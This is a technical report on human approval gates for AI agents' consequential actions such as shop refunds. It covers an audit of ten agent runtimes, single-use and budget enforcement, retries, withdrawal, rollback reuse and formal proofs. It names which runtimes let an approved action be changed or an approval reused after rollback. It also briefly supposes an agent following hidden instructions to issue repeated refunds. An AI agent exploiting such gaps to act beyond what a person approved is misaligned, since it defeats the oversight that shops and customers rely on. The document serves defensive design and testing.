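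Toraman (2026), in the draft *NOA Action Digest*, describes a value computed from an approval, which another system can store beside its own record of an event, but warns that the stored value alone doesn't show that the approved action took place. For example, a bank might store the value for an 80-dollar refund as a payment reference. This would connect the payment to the approval, but if the bank doesn't interpret references, the same value could also appear beside an 800-dollar payment. To show that the approved refund took place, the shop has to compare the actual amount and recipient with the approved ones.

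### An audit of ten agent runtimes

An agent runtime is the software that runs an agent's steps and pauses it for approval. In an October 2026 paper, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes to check whether the action that runs after the pause is the one the person approved. They ran nine with a scripted stand-in for the language model, so that a model's varying answers couldn't affect the results. They reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code. The results have twelve rows because CrewAI and AutoGen each have two approval mechanisms.

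The audit didn't count edits by the approver as a weakness. A runtime passed if nobody else could change the action after approval, either through the normal function for resuming a paused agent or by editing the saved data. It received a partial result if others could change the action only by editing the saved data. It failed if someone without access to the saved data could change what ran.

Eight of the twelve rows were measurable. Of the other four, three had no suitable approval mechanism to test, and the OpenClaw result was a judgement based on its code.

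| Result | Runtime |
|---|---|
| Pass (3) | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code, the Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Partial (1) | Google ADK |
| Fail (4) | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before tool calls |

The four failures aren't equally serious. In CrewAI, the change had to come from another part of the developer's own program, and Kodathala and colleagues rated the problem low severity. For the others, the risk depends on who can resume a paused agent. If only the shop's own trusted server can, an outsider has little opportunity to exploit the failure, but if other programs can too, the staff member's approval may offer little protection.

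An earlier report listed the problem in Agno for versions up to 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues also found it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested. A company that relied on the published range could have updated its software and wrongly assumed it was safe.

The audit is evidence that developers can't assume a built-in approval step ties approval to the exact action. Its four failures in eight don't mean that half of all agents have this weakness, because the sample is small, some runtimes have many more users than others, and developers can add their own checks. Kodathala and colleagues also designed a competing system, although they published their tests so that others can repeat them. They wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but didn't run them.

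A pass doesn't guarantee that the approver knew what she was approving, either. MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, passed because the action's arguments stay on the tool's server, where the agent can't alter them. But in a separate test of its approval forms, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical prompts, and both went through after approval. Under MCP's specification, developers should use another method for sensitive requests. If a developer overlooks that advice, an approval could be correctly bound to a payment whose amount the approver never saw.

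## Counting uses, handling retries and withdrawing approval

Checking that a refund matches its approval does not stop the agent from paying the customer twice. If a staff member approves a refund of 80 dollars on order 1001 and the agent sends the same call again, the digest still matches. The enforcement point therefore also needs a record of which approvals it has already used.

### The life cycle of an approval

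| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The agent has asked, and nobody has decided | Approved, refused or expired |
| Approved | A person has agreed, and the approval is unused | Consumed, refused or expired |
| Consumed | The enforcement point has committed the approval to one execution | Nothing |
| Refused | A person said no, or withdrew the approval before its use | Nothing |
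| Expired | The deadline passed first | Nothing |

The consumed, refused and expired states are final. If software could return a consumed approval to "approved", the agent could use it again. "Consumed" doesn't mean the refund succeeded, so the software has to record the outcome separately.

In some designs, moving a request from pending to approved starts the action, so if two shift leaders click "approve" at once, the shop might pay twice. Saha's draft requires the software to accept only one of those approvals, and none after the deadline.

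### Two requests at the same moment

An agent can easily send two copies of a request, for example when it retries because a reply is slow. Suppose the enforcement point checks that the approval is unused, pays, and then marks the approval as used:

| Time | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.00 | Reads the approval as unused | |
| 10:00:00.01 | | Reads the approval as unused |
| 10:00:00.02 | Pays 80 dollars | |
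| 10:00:00.03 | | Pays 80 dollars |
| 10:00:00.04 | Marks the approval as used | |
| 10:00:00.05 | | Marks the approval as used |

The customer receives 160 dollars, although the software checked the approval before each payment. Marking the approval before paying wouldn't be enough, because both requests could still read it as unused before either marked it. The check and the mark have to be a single indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. In a database, one conditional update can do both:

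```
UPDATE approvals
SET    state = 'consumed'
WHERE  id = 'A17'
  AND  state = 'approved'
  AND  expires_at > now()
```

The database applies conflicting updates to a record one after the other. For request A, it reports one changed record to the enforcement point, which can then pay. For request B, it finds no approval A17 in the "approved" state and reports zero changes, so the enforcement point refuses the request. The same update also rejects an expired approval.

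Every copy of the enforcement point has to use the same record. Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, warns that a record in each copy's own memory isn't enough. This draft, another individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, also requires the software to refuse the action if the record is unavailable or the result of the update is unclear.

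### When the reply gets lost

The conditional update works for the shop's own records, but the payment company keeps separate records, and the shop can't update both in one step. If the enforcement point sends the refund and the connection fails before a reply arrives, the shop can't tell whether the customer received the money.

If the enforcement point consumes the approval before sending the refund, it can't pay twice, but the customer may get nothing. If it waits for confirmation before consuming the approval, a lost reply leaves the approval still usable, and the next attempt may pay the customer again.

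Suppose the shop attempts 1,000 refunds of 80 dollars each and loses the replies to six, three of which went through. If it consumes each approval before sending the refund and never retries, three customers get no refund. They will probably complain, and the shop can then pay them. If it consumes each approval after the refund and retries, it pays three customers twice and loses 240 dollars, and those customers have less reason to get in touch. Consuming the approval first is therefore safer for refunds, and both Saha and Schrock require it.

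Saha's draft distinguishes three guarantees that people often call "exactly once":

- The agent makes at most one attempt for each permission.
- The software records one decision for each request and one outcome for each attempt.
- The action takes effect at most once.

The draft's rules can guarantee the single attempt and the records. The effect happens at the payment company, so the shop needs the company's help to guarantee that it happens only once.

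### Retrying with an idempotency key

An idempotency key provides that help. The shop can retry a refund without paying twice if both sides follow these steps:

1. The enforcement point consumes the approval and saves the exact call with a key, such as `A17-use-1`, in the same database step.
2. It sends the refund with the key.
3. If no reply arrives, it sends the saved call again with the same key.
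4. The payment company looks up the key. If it has already made that refund, it returns the original result. Otherwise, it makes the refund and saves the result.

Each retry belongs to the use that the enforcement point has already recorded, so it doesn't need another approval.

Saha recommends that the software derive the key from the permission's identifier, so that every retry has the same key. If the agent invented a new key for each attempt, the payment company would treat each retry as a new refund. A key made only from the order number and the amount would be the same for two equal refunds on one order. If a customer bought two 80-dollar kettles on one order and both arrived broken, the payment company would mistake the second refund for a retry of the first.

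The payment company also has to check and record the key in one indivisible step, or two copies could get through, as they did at the shop. It has to keep the key for as long as the shop might retry. If it deletes keys after a day and the shop retries after two, it may pay again. A backup payment company wouldn't know about the first attempt, so the shop shouldn't switch companies just because a reply is late.

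### When the outcome stays unknown

Schrock's draft on the action evidence boundary describes what to do when a system doesn't accept idempotency keys or when a retry also gets no reply. The enforcement point saves a record that it is about to act before it sends the call, then classifies the outcome as executed, failed or indeterminate. A timeout doesn't count as failure, because the payment company may have paid before the connection broke.

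The saved record matters most after a crash. If the enforcement point restarts and finds a record that it was about to send a refund, but no record of the outcome, it can't determine whether the refund was sent. It must treat the outcome as indeterminate and not send the refund again.

Someone then has to find out what happened. The shop can ask the payment company over an authenticated connection and match the answer to the original order, amount and identifier. If the refund went through, the shop records that. If the payment company confirms that the refund didn't go through, the agent can make a new request, but it can't use the old approval. If there is no clear answer, the case stays open.

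The payment company may report "no refund found" a minute after the timeout because it is still processing the original request, so the shop should check again once enough time has passed to rule that out. With other systems, checking again may never help. An email server, for example, might have no record of whether a message was sent, so a staff member has to ask the recipient or decide whether a second copy would do any harm.

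A new approval is worthwhile after a confirmed failure, even though the staff member has already agreed to the refund, because an investigation can take hours and the courier may have paid the customer by then. At three refunds in a thousand, the extra reviews would take little time.

### Counting several uses and money

A reusable approval has a counter instead of a single "used" mark. The enforcement point can check and change this counter in one step, in the same way, but it shouldn't record money as spent before it knows that the payment succeeded. It therefore reserves the amount first, carries out the action, and then either settles the reservation (records the money as spent) or releases it. If *S* is the amount already settled, *R* the amount currently reserved and *C* the cap, it can reserve another amount *a* only if

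*S + R + a ≤ C*

In the earlier example of the broken-parcel policy, the agent had refunded 345 of the 400 dollars allowed that day. Suppose two copies of the agent now each request a refund of 40 dollars. Without reservations, both could read the total as 345, calculate that a refund would bring it to 385, and pay. The real total would then be 425. With reservations, only one request fits:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Still available |
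|---|---|---|---|
| Before either request | $345 | $0 | $55 |
| The first copy reserves $40 | $345 | $40 | $15 |
| The second copy requests $40, which goes to a person | $345 | $40 | $15 |
| The first refund succeeds | $385 | $0 | $15 |

If the payment company had confirmed that the first refund failed, the enforcement point would have released the 40 dollars, leaving 55 available again.

The policy also caps the number of refunds, the weekly total and the refunds per order. Saha requires the software to check every limit before it reserves anything, and to leave all counters unchanged if any check fails. Otherwise, a refund that exceeded the daily cap could still count as one of the 20 permitted refunds, and enough refused requests would use up all 20 without anyone being paid.

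Agents that share an approval should draw on this one total where possible. Dividing the budget among them in advance removes the need for a common record but can block refunds that the full budget would cover. If two agents each received half of the remaining 55 dollars, neither could issue a 40-dollar refund.

A reservation can also get stuck if the enforcement point never reports an outcome, so a faulty agent could tie up the whole budget without spending anything. To prevent this, Saha's draft says that permissions that reserve money should normally carry a deadline. If the deadline passes without a report, the software must record the missed deadline and release the reservation.

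But the payment may already have gone through. Suppose the enforcement point pays the 40 dollars and crashes before it reports. After the deadline, the record shows 55 dollars available again, the agent spends it, and the real total for the day is 440 dollars. Schrock requires the software to keep the money reserved, or count it as spent, while the outcome is indeterminate, which is the better rule for a cap meant to limit losses. The shop could still release some reservations early if the enforcement point always saves a record before it sends a refund and never sends a refund after the deadline. Once the deadline has passed, a reservation without such a record can't have led to a payment.

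### Why an AP2 budget may not add up

In AP2, the payment protocol described earlier, a user can sign a mandate with a total budget. Kodathala and colleagues tested the checks in AP2's reference software and found that the budget limits the total of several payments only if the company that builds AP2 into its product stores the past payments and adds them up. The check compares the new payment with the budget, using whatever record of past use the calling program supplies.

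Suppose a user signs a mandate with a 400-dollar budget and the agent attempts two payments of 300 dollars each. If the integrator supplies the record of the first payment when checking the second, the software adds up a total of 600 dollars and refuses the second payment. If the integrator stores nothing, the software checks each payment separately against the 400-dollar budget, and both pass. The researchers describe this as a problfor integrators, not a break in the signed mandate.

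A signature can't show whether an approval has already been used. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that AP2 mandates have digital signatures, a link to a particular key and an expiry time. These show that the mandate is genuine, unaltered and in date, all of which is still true after the agent has spent the budget.

The integrator also has to keep the total where every payment can be counted. According to AP2's documentation, the payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment networks and the merchant's payment processor. If an agent shops with several merchants, each processor may handle only some of the payments. The credential provider, which manages the user's payment method, seems better placed to keep a complete total. It would need to reserve the money before approving each payment.

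*ActWithin* (2026) notes that AP2's guidance also describes fixed checks around the agent's signing key to prevent overlapping mandates. Such a check could stop the agent from signing a second payment while the first is unresolved, but only if the agent can't reach the key without going through the check.

### Withdrawing an approval

Withdrawal can take effect almost at once if the enforcement point checks the shared record before every execution. It already has to do this to count uses, and the same conditional update can confirm that nobody has withdrawn the approval.

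Even then, a withdrawal can arrive too late. If a refund consumes its approval at 10:00:00.49 and a shift leader clicks "withdraw" at 10:00:00.50, the refund goes ahead. The screen should show her that it did, because she may still be able to cancel the refund at the payment company. In Saha's draft, such a reversal is a new action that has to pass all the usual checks.

The delay is longer when enforcement points keep local copies of approvals or accept signed tokens without consulting a shared record. If a local copy updates every five minutes, an agent following hidden instructions could request an 80-dollar refund every second, for 300 refunds totaling 24,000 dollars, before the withdrawal reached that copy. A shared 400-dollar cap would still limit the total to 400 dollars, but separate counts in several local copies would not reliably do so. In the earlier formula for the largest loss,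 *min(C, rvt)*, *t* must therefore include the time the withdrawal takes to reach every enforcement point.

Short-lived approvals, like the tokens in Thallapelly's design, limit this delay because they expire without any message being sent. For a week-long approval, the shop needs a working way to withdraw it.

Saha's draft includes a kill switch for when the shop needs to stop everything. The software must check the switch before any policy. The switch applies even to actions that a person approved before someone turned it on, and every copy of the decision service must have the new setting before making its next decision.

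If the enforcement point loses its connection to the service that holds the approvals, Saha recommends that it refuse every action the policy governs. For a shop, a ten-minute pause in refunds usually does less harm than ten minutes of refunds that nobody can stop. An operator can instead let the enforcement point continue with a saved list of low-risk actions that need no budget or approval. The draft also lets an operator allow all actions, but software must never do this by default.

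Withdrawal also has to reach agents that received the approval from another agent. If they all use the original record, one change to it stops them all. If the shop divided the approval into separate approvals, the software has to track and withdraw each one.

### How far "once" reaches

The EP authorization receipt, mentioned earlier as a signed record of one approved action, shows how easily a designer can claim too much. In July 2026, Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, published revision 06 of the draft, and revision 07 followed the same month with a narrower claim:

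| | Revision 06 | Revision 07 |
|---|---|---|
| Where single use holds | Everywhere ("at most once, globally") | Among systems that share one record of used approvals |
| What an offline check of the receipt can show about reuse | That a person approved the action exactly once | Not whether an unconnected system used the same approval |

The earlier claim can't be true because anyone can copy a signed file. Suppose an agent presents copies of the same approval to two payment companies that keep separate records. Using one copy doesn't change the other, so both companies find a valid signature and no earlier use, and both could pay.

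The narrower wording describes what such a system can deliver. A shop with offices in New York and London has the same choice. If each office keeps its own record, the agent can use the same approval once in each. A shared record prevents this, but an office that loses its connection has to stop executing approved actions or risk a second execution.

As a partial solution, Schrock's revision 11, from August 2026, requires each approval to name its intended recipient, and any system that receives an approval to check that it is the one named. If an approval names one payment company, the other should refuse it. In practice, this could come close to global single use if every system makes the check and the named company keeps a single record. Schrock still doesn't claim that it prevents reuse across independent systems.

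Revision 11 also accounts for lost replies. If someone presents the same set of signed approvals twice, the server may return the permission it issued the first time, but it can't issue a second, independent one.

### Restoring an earlier state

Even a single shared record can fail if someone replaces it with an older copy. In their audit of agent runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues tried to use approvals twice, both with and without first restoring an earlier state of the run. Five runtimes accepted an approval only once as long as the run continued normally, but let it authorise a second execution after a rollback:

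- OpenAI Agents SDK
- LangGraph
- Google ADK
- Agno
- Pydantic AI

These runtimes store the approval with the rest of the run, without giving it its own nonce or expiry time. Suppose a runtime saves a run just after a staff member approves a refund, and then pays the refund. If a developer restores the saved copy, the approval is unused again and the runtime can pay a second time. CrewAI's check before tool calls and AutoGen's approval for running code passed the test because they request a new approval for every call.

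Developers have to test both binding and single use, because a framework can pass one test and fail the other. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed the binding test, but its approvals became usable again after a rollback. CrewAI's check failed on binding but passed on single use. Updates can also fix only part of the problem. In Agno 3.0.9 and 3.0.10, an approval worked twice even without a rollback. Version 3.1.3 fixed that, but a rollback still allowed a second execution.

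A rollback can happen without an attacker, since developers restore saved runs to recover from errors or try a different approach. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual advice, to make calls safe to retry, assumes that the program will send the same call again. An AI agent may write a slightly different one. If the agent rewords a refund request and the software makes a new idempotency key from the new wording, the payment company will treat the request as a new refund.

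Zheng and colleagues reproduced both such duplicate actions and the reuse of credentials the agent had already consumed in a proof-of-concept experiment. They also found that users of several frameworks had independently reported the problem. Their remedy is to record irreversible effects and check that record after a restore. The software can then return the earlier result or treat the restored run as a separate branch. Other research is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

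The shop should keep its record of used approvals outside anything a developer might roll back. It also needs a plan for restoring the approval database itself. If it restores last night's copy at noon, the counters will be too low, and approvals that the agent used this morning may become available again. Approvals that expire after 15 minutes are harmless, because any in last night's copy will have expired. The shop should suspend longer-lasting approvals until it has corrected the counters from the payment company's records.

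### What the formal proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues also proved limits on how many executions can occur in Agent Step-Up, their experimental gateway. They used Tamarin, a program that checks whether a security property holds for every possible sequence of events in a model. In their model, the attacker controls the agent, chooses all its calls and sees everything the gateway returns.

The researchers proved that one approval identifier can lead to at most one execution, and that a reusable approval with a limit of *n* uses can lead to at most *n*. These proofs need no assumptions about people or devices, because a use counts whether or not the approver understood what they were approving. Most of their other proofs need at least one such assumption, for example that the approver decides from the gateway's description instead of the agent's explanation. When the researchers removed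 the consumption step from the model, the single-use property failed, but the other properties they checked still held.

They also proved that no use of a reusable approval can exceed the approved amount *a*, although this does need the assumptions. Together, the two limits cap the total at *na*. An approval for five payments of up to 150 dollars can therefore pay out at most 750 dollars.

However, these proofs are about a model, which can differ from the running program. In the trials described earlier, an agent could always repeat a payment with an unbound approval, but the Tamarin model of unbound approvals satisfied the single-use property. The model was evidently stricter than the version in the trials, at least on this point.

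The researchers also assume that the gateway's computer and stored records are trustworthy, so the proofs don't cover what happens after a backup is restored. Their model leaves out expiry times and any free text that a reusable approval allows to vary. Proving that the gateway executes an approved call once also doesn't prove that an outside payment company pays once.

Schrock acknowledges the same limits in the authorization receipts draft. Its formal checks include a model in which removing consumption let an attacker replay a receipt, but revision 07 says the checks don't establish that real-world effects happen exactly once or that the production code matches the model. Such proofs help find design mistakes, but a shop still has to test its software by sending two requests at the same time, cutting the connection after a payment and restoring an old copy of the run.

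### Older systems with single-use permissions

OAuth uses single-use codes. After a user agrees to let an app access her account, the server gives the app a code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The OAuth 2.0 specification (2012) forbids apps from using a code more than once and recommends that codes last no longer than ten minutes. If a code arrives a second time, the server must refuse it and should, if possible, revoke the tokens it issued the first time.

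Revoking those tokens makes sense because a second attempt may mean someone stole the code, and the thief may have used it first. But a legitimate app that retries after a lost reply looks much the same. If OAuth tokens are revoked by mistake, the user may just have to grant access again. For a refund, cancelling the original payment because of a retry would be unfair to the customer, so a shop should distinguish a retry with the same key and caller from other attempts to reuse an approval.

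In OAuth, the app exchanges a single-use code for an access token that it can normally use many times. An agent platform could therefore copy OAuth's rules for codes and still give the agent a reusable permission.

Access-control systems based on formal logic also have to handle permissions that run out, such as the right to open a door once. A user presents credentials and a formal proof that the credentials permit the action. In ordinary logic, the proof can use the same assumption repeatedly, but in linear logic, using an assumption consumes it, so a credential for opening a door once can't support a proof that the user may open it twice.

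But logic alone can't stop someone from reusing a proof, so the system also needs to record each credential's uses and confirm that the credential is still available. If an action depends on several limited credentials, the system should consume all of them or none, much like Saha's rule for budgets. It should consume them only when the user exercises the permission, not while the software is checking whether a valid proof exists. Similarly, an agent could check whether a refund would fit within an approval without using up any of it.
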